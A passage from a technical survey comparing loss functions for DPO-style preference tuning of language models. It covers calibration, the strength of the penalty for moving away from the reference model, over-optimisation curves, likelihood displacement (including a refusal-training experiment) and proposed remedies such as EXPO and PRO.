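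Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment on an exponential loss modified to level off at a value a for misordered pairs. They tuned the 2-billion-parameter instruction model of Gemma 2 for 200 steps of eight pairs each. A Gemini model then compared its answers with those of a model tuned on the ordinary exponential loss. The modified loss won 53.0% of comparisons with a = 3, 54.5% with a = 6 and 44.6% with a = 10, averaged over two runs. With a = 10, the two losses are identical for all margins above −1.6, so they should have produced the most similar models, yet this result was the furthest from 50%. Chance differences between runs are a likely explanation, and Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment.

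### Ratio matching

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) generalises DPO in a different way, keeping the Bradley–Terry optimum but changing how the model approaches it. It starts from the ratio R = exp(−m). At DPO's optimum, R equals (1 − p)/p, the odds that the rejected response would win, so training can aim to match R to these odds.

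Their method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence. This takes a strictly convex function h and a tangent line to it at the model's ratio, and measures how far h lies above the line at the true ratio. Nobody knows the true ratio for a given pair, but Kim and colleagues show that the divergence equals, up to a constant, the average of

h′(R) · R − h(R) − h′(1/R),

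which requires only the recorded preferences. Every valid h leads to DPO's optimum if the model is flexible enough. KLIEP and LSIF in the table are older methods for estimating ratios of probabilities, and the halved exponential is another member of the family.

| Loss | f(m) | Weight at m = −4 | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
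| Halved exponential | 2 · exp(−m/2) | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| KLIEP | exp(−m) − m | 55.6 | 2 | 1.02 |
| LSIF | exp(−2m) − 2 · exp(m) | 5,962 | 4 | 109 |

All four losses have weights that satisfy w(−m) = exp(m) · w(m), so the model learns the full log-odds from each. The exponential loss satisfies this condition once its margin is halved. KLIEP applies the two-part loss from the choice-theory construction to each pair in both orders. Its extra −m term makes the model learn the full log-odds instead of the half it learns from the exponential loss.

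The losses share an optimum but can train a model very differently. When a pair has only one label and the model has memorised it, nothing offsets the gradient that raises the margin. As the margin grows, this gradient fades under logistic loss, stays near 1 under KLIEP, and grows exponentially under LSIF. The KLIEP and LSIF losses have no lower bound on such a pair, so the theorem about optima does not prevent the margin from growing indefinitely.

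Kim and colleagues tested BPO losses on dialogue with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The losses improved on DPO in both win rate and response entropy, a measure of diversity. Two earlier generalisations of DPO had improved one measure while worsening the other. A variant called SBA, which rescales the gradient, achieved the best balance. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BPO won 55.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers.

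Since DPO has the same optimum, these gains must come from how the losses behave when training steps are limited, each pair has only one label, and the model cannot fit everything. Step size and the distance moved from the reference model also affect win rate and entropy, so the shape of the loss may not explain all of the gains.

### An unknown link

Raters' preferences may not follow the logistic curve. If their judgements contain normally distributed noise, they might prefer the better response 84% of the time when the utility gap is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 2. The log-odds are 1.67 and 3.76, so doubling the gap more than doubles the log-odds. DPO can't fit these preferences exactly, even though every response has a well-defined utility.

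In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) estimates the link along with the model. If the best model for the true rewards is among those that training can reach, the preference probability for a pair is an unknown, non-decreasing function of ρ alone. One of Kallus's methods finds, for every candidate model, the non-decreasing function that makes the labels most probable, then chooses the model with the highest resulting likelihood. β doesn't affect this choice, because the function can be rescaled to offset any change in the scale of ρ. The developer fixes the scale separately by limiting the KL divergence.

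Even with an unrestricted curve, preference data can fix the scores up to scale if they compare enough responses to the same prompt, whereas the hinge leaves only the order of the responses. This is because score gaps add up. Suppose two sets of scores both explain the data, so that some increasing function g turns the gaps of one into the gaps of the other. Since gaps add up in both sets, g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v) for all the gaps that occur. An increasing function with this property is a straight line, so the two sets differ only in scale. Typical preference data have one pair per prompt and do not meet the condition directly, so the model has to generalise across prompts.

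Kallus proves that the method approaches the optimal model as the data grow, but not how quickly. Because choosing a new curve for every candidate can make the objective jagged, Kallus also offers a smoother version that estimates the curve by regression. Both versions can handle uniformly flipped labels without knowing the flip rate, because such flips only flatten the curve. Both also assume that one curve holds for all prompts, which fails if raters are more careful with some questions than with others.

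### Models that cannot separate every pair

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, question whether calibration is useful for real networks, which can't represent every function. They ask for consistency within a restricted class of models, meaning a bound on each model's ranking error in terms of its excess loss. They prove that no useful bound exists for any of the standard losses if there are near-synonyms, pairs that every model in the class scores almost equally.

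If the data consist entirely of one such pair, with one response always preferred, every model's margin is close to zero, so its loss is close to f(0). A model that gives all responses the same score therefore has nearly the lowest possible loss, but it doesn't rank either response above the other, which Mohri and Zhong count as an error rate of 100%.

The argument is correct, but it describes a worst case. Confusing near-synonyms does little harm in practice. The assumption also requires a single limit on how steep all the models' scores can be. The theorem separately assumes that some model orders the pair correctly. If developers could scale up that model's scores freely, the gap between the pair's scores would not stay small. Finite training imposes some limit, but it may not constrain the scores on pairs that matter.

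To fix this, they require a minimum gap γ by replacing f(m) with f(m − γ), as SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, already does. Their method, SA-DPO, makes γ larger for responses that differ more in meaning. They also argue that, for models of limited capacity, the squared loss and a cubed version of the hinge loss give better guarantees than the logistic loss. On two preference data sets, SA-DPO outperformed both DPO and SimPO, with a head-to-head win rate of 58.5%. This result supports adapting the gap but does not test the theorem.

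A gap also makes the learned margin overstate the raters' preference. With γ = 1 and an 80–20 split, the best logistic margin rises from 1.39 to 2.15, which the usual link would convert to a 90% preference. Zhou and colleagues fit a constant gap into their theory by assuming that raters sometimes decline to choose. At γ = 1, raters would have to abstain on 46% of comparisons between equally good responses, but the usual preference data contain no abstentions.

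### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real raters, so the most direct tests of these claims use simulated raters. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, replaced responses with numbers between −10 and 10. Their simulated rater's preferred distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a wide peak at 2.5 with the rest. The rater chose between two numbers with probabilities proportional to their densities, which is the Bradley–Terry model with the log-density as the score.

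Dumoulin and colleagues trained a small network on 32,768 such choices with the logistic loss, and its scores closely reproduced both peaks. The exponential loss would halve the log-density, giving the square root of the density, rescaled. The narrow peak's share would then fall from 40% to about 29%. They also found that the method can produce badly tuned models when its assumption about how raters choose is wrong, for instance when it treats people with different views as a single rater.

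*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, October 2026) compared the logistic, exponential, hinge, squared, truncated quadratic and Savage losses for estimating the unknown mean of a normal distribution from up to 10,000 samples. Each sample was labelled "good" if it lay close enough to the true mean and "bad" otherwise, with about half in each group. Every estimator minimised the negative log-likelihood of the samples plus one of the six losses on the labels. Over 200 repetitions, all six performed about equally well.

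This evidence that the losses are interchangeable is weaker than it looks. The labels apply to single samples and contain no errors or disagreement, so the losses' differences at an 80–20 split don't matter here. Only one number is unknown, and the likelihood term could estimate it without any labels. In the same problem, treating the labels as strict constraints and discarding every mean that contradicted one of them gave a much larger improvement. The error then shrank in proportion to 1/n for n samples, compared with 1/√n for the estimators that minimised an average loss. That approach depends on perfect labels, because a single wrong one can rule out the true mean.

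## Loss shape, scale and distance from the starting model

Both the loss curve and β affect how far a model moves from its reference model. An experiment that swaps one curve for another but keeps β fixed therefore changes both the shape of the loss and how strongly it penalizes that movement.

### The penalty inside each curve

While the margins stay close to zero, as they do early in training, a quadratic approximates any smooth loss curve well:

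f(m) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · m + ½ · f″(0) · m².

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the linear term rewards the model for favouring the preferred response. The squared term grows whichever way the margin moves, so it penalises distance from the reference model. Tang and colleagues substitute m = βρ and complete the square, which gives

A · (κβρ − 1)² + constant, where κ = |f″(0)/f′(0)| and A is a positive number.

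Near the start, any such loss therefore behaves like the squared loss with κβ in place of β. The ratio κ is the strength of the penalty relative to the reward.

| Loss | f′(0) | f″(0) | κ | β of the matching squared loss when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Savage | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
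| Hinge | −1 | 0 | – | – |

The hinge loss is a straight line around m = 0, so the formula would give κ = 0 and no penalty. The approximation uses only the loss's shape at m = 0, so it does not account for the hinge becoming flat at m = 1.

Comparing losses at the same β is therefore unfair. If DPO and IPO both use β = 0.1, DPO has half the relative penalty of IPO and would need β = 0.2 to match it. If IPO then shows a lower KL divergence, the stronger penalty might be the only reason. The shared β may also be close to the best value for one loss and far from the best value for the other.

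Matching κβ makes the losses comparable only at the start. The table compares them later in training, giving the margin after time t (in units of 1/β²) and again assuming that gradient descent acts directly on a single margin. Each loss is rescaled so that its gradient weight starts at 1.

| Loss | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
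| Hinge | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.62 |
| Savage | 0.10 | 0.76 | 2.27 | 3.61 |
| Logistic | 0.10 | 0.79 | 2.90 | 5.28 |

The exponential loss has the same κ as the squared loss and follows it closely until about t = 1. After that, its tail still produces a gradient, and it ends up much nearer the logistic loss.

### A penalty on the dataset's responses

The squared term penalises the average of ½ρ² over the pairs in the training data. RLHF penalises the KL divergence, which is an average over responses the model produces. Tang and colleagues show the two penalties are closely related. Let d(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and s(y) = ∇ log π(y), and let two responses be drawn independently from the current model.

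1. For a fixed pair, ρ is d₁ − d₂, so the gradient of ½ρ² is (d₁ − d₂)(s₁ − s₂).
2. Probabilities always sum to one, so s averages to zero over the model's own responses. The cross terms d₁s₂ and d₂s₁ therefore average to zero.
3. What remains is twice the average of d · s, and the average of d · s is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence.

(The paper omits the factor of two and gives the two gradients as equal, but this does not affect the argument.) Both penalties thus push squared log-ratio differences towards zero, but they cover different responses.

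In the earlier example with three possible responses, the data compare only a and b. If each response starts with a probability of one third and the tuned model gives a and b 5% each and c 90%, then ρ is zero and so is the dataset penalty, although the KL divergence is 0.70. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) formalizes this gap in a theorem, constructing cases where the KL divergence can grow without limit under both DPO and IPO because the reference model covers the possible responses poorly.

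Reducing one penalty does not always reduce the other, although both are zero when the tuned and reference models are identical. Tang and colleagues give a counterexample in which each response is a single number. The reference distribution is a mixture of three normal distributions centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The tuned distribution is the same mixture shifted by c, the only trainable parameter. The data come from three narrower peaks at random locations.

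The dataset penalty has several local minima for c between −1 and 1, some far from zero. Gradient descent can settle at one of these and leave the KL divergence large. The penalty compares the two distributions only where there are data, so a badly shifted mixture can happen to match well at three narrow spots. Tang and colleagues needed no more than five random draws to find such cases.

Tang and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence and the dataset penalty while training language models to summarise. The two rose and fell together when β was large, but when β was small, the penalty grew quickly and the two were only loosely related. They add that even where the two were well correlated, the KL divergence varied by an order of magnitude more than the penalty. This is true in absolute terms, since the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3, but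 both varied by a factor of 100. Holding down the dataset penalty therefore gives a developer some control over the KL divergence, at least close to the reference model.

### Over-optimisation curves

As fine-tuning moves a model away from the reference model, the model first improves and then gets worse. Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimisation for RLHF in 2023. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the pattern as true quality rising as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then falling once the divergence passes a certain point.

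DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same hump appears. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the data set. The win rates fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used,

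quality = d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence,

with constants a and b fitted to the results. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the hump is better established than its exact formula.

With weak penalties, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest models began to decline almost at once.

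IPO reached a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β, as the values of κ and the tails predict, and suffered less from over-optimisation. The lower divergence makes the reduced over-optimisation harder to interpret, because runs that stay closer to the reference model may never reach the region where quality falls. The hinge loss performed much like DPO, even though its target margin is finite.

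*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) attributes over-optimisation in offline training to data that contain too little information about the responses the model moves towards. If this is right, models trained on the same pairs with different losses should start to over-optimise at similar distances from the starting model.

### Six losses against a known standard

Tang and colleagues tested this directly. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its preferences as correct. They used it both to relabel the training pairs and, later, to judge the results.

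They then trained much smaller models on the relabelled pairs with each of their six losses. The paper gives the size of these models as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 2,000. The learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00003, and the values of β included 0.01 and 100. They used the large model to compare each checkpoint's summaries for 256 training prompts with those of a fixed opponent, which had been trained online against the large model.

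For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence, but the β needed to reach it differed between losses. The table uses the 90th percentile of the win rates during training as the best performance at each β.

| Loss | κ | β with the best win rate | KL divergence at large β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 1 | about 1 | lowest |
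| Hinge | – | about 10 | in between |
| Exponential | 1 | about 10 | highest |
| Logistic, Savage | 0.5 | about 10 | highest |

The exponential loss had a slightly higher peak than the others, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is significant. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and even if all six losses were equally good, one would have the highest measured peak by chance.

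κ alone does not predict these results. It would put the best β for the logistic loss at twice that for the squared loss and make the exponential loss match the squared one. The tail explains more. In the single-margin calculation, the squared loss with β = 1 ends at ρ = 1. After a training time of 100, the exponential loss needs β = 9.0 to end at the same ρ, the logistic loss 9.9 and the Savage loss 5.4. These values are close to the observed shift from about 1 to about 10, and they put the exponential loss beside the logistic loss, as the measured KL divergences do.

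The agreement warrants caution. The same calculation gives β = 1 for the hinge loss, which peaked near β = 10. The peak positions are also rough, and another passage in the paper puts the best β for the logistic loss near 1.

At small β, all six losses led to similar KL divergences. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the loose link between the dataset penalty and the KL divergence far from the reference model. A simpler possible explanation is the scale of the margin. At β = 0.01, a shift of ρ = 50 produces a margin of only 0.5. At that margin, the logistic loss keeps 76% of its starting weight, the exponential loss 61% and the squared loss 50%, so the training signal from every loss is still strong.

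### A second test on human labels

In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues trained models on the original human labels. They then used a prompted PaLM-2 model to compare the tuned models' summaries with those of the supervised starting model on 2,000 examples.

Nearly all of the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, again with similar peaks, and all did worse when β was large. The best values were roughly a tenth of those in the first experiment, although the task was the same. The labels, the judge and the opponent had all changed, so it is unclear which of them moved the optimum. Still, a β that works well for one set of labels may work poorly for another.

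Tang and colleagues also compared the six losses at β = 0.1 and found their performance mostly similar. This is fairer than most comparisons at a shared β, because every loss worked reasonably well at that value.

### The case for curvature

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, got a different result on a very similar task. They found that the squared loss clearly outperformed the logistic loss, and they attribute this to the squared loss's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes.

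Where a curve is nearly flat, a low loss says little about whether the margin is right. Under the logistic loss, margins of 7 and 14 differ in loss by less than 0.001. Under the squared loss, moving from the target of 1 to a margin of 2 costs a full unit. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a bound on the KL divergence between an ideal model and the trained one. Let ε be the trained model's excess loss, R the largest size that ρ can take, and c the smallest curvature of the loss over that range. Leaving out constants that depend on how well the data cover good responses, the bound is

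√(ε/c) + exp(R) · ε/c.

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The bound therefore soon becomes useless for the logistic loss.

A 770-million-parameter model was trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries for 20,000 steps, using each loss with β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss did about equally well at all three values, and its reported results use 0.5. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model.

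Performance improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. Under the logistic loss it peaked at 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under the squared loss it stayed near its peak. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell sharply under the logistic loss and only mildly under the squared loss.

| Loss | Average ρ at the end | Curvature at that point |
|---|---|---|
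| Logistic | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared | 4.7 | 2.0 |

The table gives the curvature with respect to the margin m, but the bound uses the curvature with respect to ρ. Switching from m to ρ multiplies the curvature by β², which widens the gap further, to 0.0000066 against 0.5.

These figures fit the theory, but they do not establish that curvature is the cause, because a finite target would also keep ρ small and prevent the collapse. Training with the truncated quadratic could separate the two explanations, since it has a finite target but no curvature beyond m = 1. Agarwal and colleagues did not train with it. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, its best β and KL divergence were similar to those of the squared loss, which supports the finite-target explanation. The hinge loss also has a finite target, but it resembled DPO in the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, which is evidence against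 that explanation.

The theorem is also limited as a guide to choosing a loss because it defines the ideal model as the one that minimises the given loss, so the bounds for two losses measure distances to different models. It further assumes that a single model can reach the best margin for every pair, which is rarely possible with the squared loss on Bradley–Terry data. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind the squared loss is the less realistic one.

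### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies used the same kind of task and similar models but differed in several ways that affect how far a model moves.

| | Tang and colleagues, known standard | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | From an 11-billion-parameter model | From people |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 and 0.00003 | 0.0001 |
| Values of β | Included 0.01 and 100 | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 |
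| Extra KL penalty | None reported | Yes, with a weight of 0.005 |
| Judge | The model that supplied the labels | Gemini, told to prefer very short summaries |
| Comparison | Best results over β and training time | One chosen β, followed through training |

The last row accounts for most of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues compared the losses at their best β and stopping point and found little difference. Agarwal and colleagues trained with each loss for 20,000 steps, long after performance with the logistic loss had peaked. With batches of 32, the peak came after 64,000 pairs, which would be one pass over the data if they used as many comparisons as Zhao and colleagues did for the same task. The remaining 18,000 steps would then be nine more passes. Since performance rose at a similar rate with both losses before the peak, the logistic loss's main problem was the decline afterwards.

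The penalties also differed about tenfold near the starting model, where the logistic loss with β = 0.1 acts like a squared loss with β = 0.05, while the squared loss was run with β = 0.5. The learning rate, at least three times as high as in the other study, would have moved the model away from its starting point faster.

Agarwal and colleagues tried the logistic loss at β = 1 and found that it did worse than at β = 0.1. They don't say whether they judged each β by its best checkpoint or its last. Choosing by the best checkpoint would favour a model that is only weakly constrained to stay near the starting model, improves quickly and then collapses. In the single-margin calculation, a run that ends at ρ = 73 with β = 0.1 would end at only about 12 with β = 1, so a larger β might well have prevented the collapse but lowered the peak.

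The judge's instructions may also have affected the results. Agarwal and colleagues asked Gemini to act as a rater who prefers very short and high-quality summaries. If the logistic loss made summaries longer during training, this judge would have marked them down more than a neutral judge would have.

In a later comparison, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same summarisation task. They tuned both settings for each method, searching at least six values of β and four learning rates. On 500 posts, GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's summary to the reference summary 91.2% of the time for DPO and 91.4% for IPO. The sampling error of each figure is about 1.3 points, so the two are indistinguishable.

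The choice between these two losses therefore seems to matter little on this task for a developer who can test many checkpoints and values of β. The squared loss is safer for a developer who must fix the length of training in advance, since it did well at all three values of β and maintained its performance long after performance with the logistic loss had collapsed. Neither study ran the logistic loss at β = 10 with the higher learning rate, so it is unclear whether a stronger penalty would make it as stable.

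## What no change of loss curve can fix

The margin depends only on how much more one log-probability has risen than the other. Adding the same amount to both changes neither the margin nor any loss of the form f(m). Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination.

In the earlier example, the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −45, and tuning moved them to −58 and −52. Suppose tuning had moved them to −70 and −64 instead. The preferred response then falls by 10 and the rejected one by 19, so ρ is still 9. With β = 0.1, the margin is still 0.9, so every curve f gives the same loss in both cases (0.34 for the logistic loss). But the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before tuning, whereas in the original example it became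 about 7 times more likely.

For a single pair, the curve also has no say in which outcome occurs. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step changes log π(y_w) in proportion to

β · w(m) · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l).

The loss curve affects the gradient step only through the weight w(m). While that weight is positive, the step lowers the preferred response's probability whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's is longer. A finite-margin loss can limit the fall because it stops increasing the margin sooner. This fits the milder fall Agarwal and colleagues saw under the squared loss.

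### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so if the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse.

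The mechanism is easiest to see with answers of one token. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector h and scores each token by the inner product of h with that token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h along the difference between their vectors. Every other token's score rises or falls depending on how its vector aligns with that difference.

An invented example has three tokens, each with a number for how negative it is: −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 2 for Never. A fixed term for each token sets the starting probabilities. The difference between No and Never is 1 − 2 = −1, so training lowers h. Lowering h by 1 reduces No's score by 1 and Never's by 2, and raises Yes's by 1.

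| Change in h | ρ | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| −1 | 1 | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| −2 | 2 | 24% | 0.4% | 76% |

No differs from Never in being less negative, and Yes is less negative still. The squared loss with β = 1 would stop at ρ = 1, in the middle row. With β = 0.1, its target is ρ = 10, and by then Yes has practically all of the probability.

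Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, gave each model one pass of supervised tuning on the preferred token, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
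|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of Yes |

The last row is a benign case. Results were similar with IPO instead of DPO, and with base models that had no supervised tuning. Earlier explanations were based on limited model capacity or conflicts between training examples, but neither naturally explains the results when the training data are one prompt and two tokens.

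For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES, from the hidden vectors. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred response and H_l the sum along the rejected one. The score is H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖², which has the same form as the condition on the gradients above. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely trainable and sets several coefficients to one, so they tested the score by training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which had been proposed earlier as a way to spot troublesome pairs, did not predict the fall.

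### Training a model to refuse

The refusal experiment had a more worrying result. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO, solely to make the models refuse more.

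On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. As with "No" over "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal over another moved probability away from refusing.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a major drawback, and a developer who knows that the goal is refusal could just leave out pairs with two refusals. The score would be more useful where responses are harder to sort into types. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement there is probably benign much of the time.

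Later papers treat displacement as an established problem and describe more of its forms. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes a general fall in the probability of both responses from "squeezing", in which probability collects on outputs the model already favoured, and from an especially severe fall in regions that were already unlikely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement to pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks a remedy by changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model and keeps the loss curve unchanged.

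### Limits shared by a whole family of losses

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, made a broader argument against losses on the margin, which Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, developed further. They consider every loss of the form

ψ(μ(z_w) − μ(z_l)), where z = π(y)/π₀(y).

Here μ is any increasing function, and ψ is any smooth curve with at most one valley. Setting μ to the logarithm gives nearly all the losses discussed so far.

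In their main theorem, Hu and colleagues assume an ideal model π* that gives every response some probability. The reference model already equals π* on some prompts and is poor on others, and the training pairs are sampled from the reference model. They prove that if the exact minimiser of such a loss comes closer to π* where the reference model is poor, it must move away from π* where the reference model already equals it. This happens because these losses start from zero margin and apply the same β on every prompt, whether or not the model needs to change there.

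For example, suppose raters prefer *a* to *b* 80% of the time, and the ideal model produces *a* 80% of the time and *b* 20%. If the reference model already does this, it needs no change. But DPO with β = 1 multiplies the odds of *a* over *b* by 4, from 4 to 16, so the trained model produces *a* 94% of the time.

A second theorem shows that as β shrinks, DPO and IPO move the model from the reference model to the single best response, rather than to π* as one might hope. No loss in the family reaches π* in this limit in general. With one label per pair, DPO ignores the reference model at every β, as Azar and colleagues had argued.

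Hu and colleagues propose two replacements, both called EXPO. One minimises

log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)) − λ · log π(y),

where y is a fresh sample from the reference model. The first term is the logistic loss with β = 1 and no reference model, so at its minimum the model's odds match the raters' odds. The second is a supervised loss that holds the model near the reference model and needs no labels. In the 80–20 example both terms are smallest at 80%, so the good prompt stays as it was. The other version fits π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) to a weighted average of its reference value and the label, using a squared error. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it still allows both to fall together.

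In a three-response bandit with ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO recovered all three probabilities, while DPO and IPO collapsed onto the best response. With GPT-4 as the judge, both versions of EXPO also beat DPO and IPO when used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues.

The weak point is the goal of reproducing the raters' split. RLHF deliberately favours good responses more strongly than raters' odds do, so moving from 80% to 94% is a fault only under that goal. The goal looks odd for open-ended text. If raters prefer a good answer to any given string of gibberish 9,999 times in 10,000, a model that matched their odds would give each such string about a ten-thousandth of the good answer's probability. There are vastly more than 10,000 such strings, so together they would take nearly all the probability. EXPO avoids this in practice because its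 second term keeps the model close to the reference model.

### Adding a supervised term

The most direct fix for displacement is to add −λ · log π(y_w) to the loss, much as SLiC-HF does. If both responses' log-probabilities fall by 1, the margin is unchanged but the loss rises by λ. The logistic weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the supervised term's weight stays at λ, so the supervised term eventually outweighs the preference pair's downward pull on log π(y_w).

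In the refusal experiment, this supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusal rates further. Guo and colleagues object that an extra supervised signal may work against the purpose of preference tuning. The preferred response may be only the better of two poor ones, but the term still trains the model to imitate it.

A closely related method applies the supervised loss to samples from the reference model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that this combination can still over-optimise. Earlier proofs of its safety assumed that the set of models reachable by training is convex, which is unrealistic for a neural network.

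### Restoring the full regulariser

Guo and colleagues start from a way of splitting the logistic loss. Since f(−m) = f(m) + m,

f(m) = −m/2 + ½ · [f(m) + f(−m)].

The first part pushes the margin up with constant force. The second is the same for m and −m, so it doesn't depend on the label. It is smallest at m = 0 and acts as a penalty on moving away from the reference model. This penalty could also be computed on unlabelled pairs, but DPO computes it only on labelled ones. Guo and colleagues trace underdetermination to that restriction.

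Computing the penalty over all possible responses is infeasible, so proximalized preference optimization (PRO) groups every response outside the labelled data into one "hyper response" H. For a prompt with a single pair, the probability of H is 1 − π(y_w) − π(y_l), which takes almost no computation. The simplest version of PRO keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pair and adds a pretend tie between each labelled response and H. The loss for a tie at margin m is ½ · [f(m) + f(−m)].

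This separates the two outcomes described at the start of this section. H has nearly all of the probability throughout, so a response's margin against H is β times the change in that response's log-probability.

| Final log-probabilities | Margins against H | Loss on the labelled pair | Loss on the two ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| −58 and −52 | 0.2 and −0.7 | 0.34 | 1.45 |
| −70 and −64 | −1.0 and −1.9 | 0.34 | 1.90 |

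When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogues with β = 0.1, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. The judge was told to value conciseness, which would have magnified the difference in win rate. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, PRO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2%, against 18.4% for DPO. The uncorrected rates were nearly equal, at 19.6% and 19.8%. These are each method's best results over several values of β.

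PRO does not control how probability is divided within H. It can stop a refusal from losing probability, but a harmful answer can still take probability from other unlabelled answers. For long responses, H holds nearly all the probability before and after training, so fixing its total does little to constrain how that probability is divided. PRO also has an extra strength setting, α, which can greatly affect results. In a variant for single responses marked good or bad, with 99% of the good ones removed, raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate from 5.6% to 57.2%.

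### A different link function

χPO, the method proposed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keeps the logistic curve and changes what goes into it. DPO's margin uses log z, where z = π(y)/π₀(y). χPO uses z + log z and clips the resulting margin to a fixed range. The new term comes from adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of z over the model's responses, and the χ² divergence averages z itself, so it penalises large increases in probability far more heavily.

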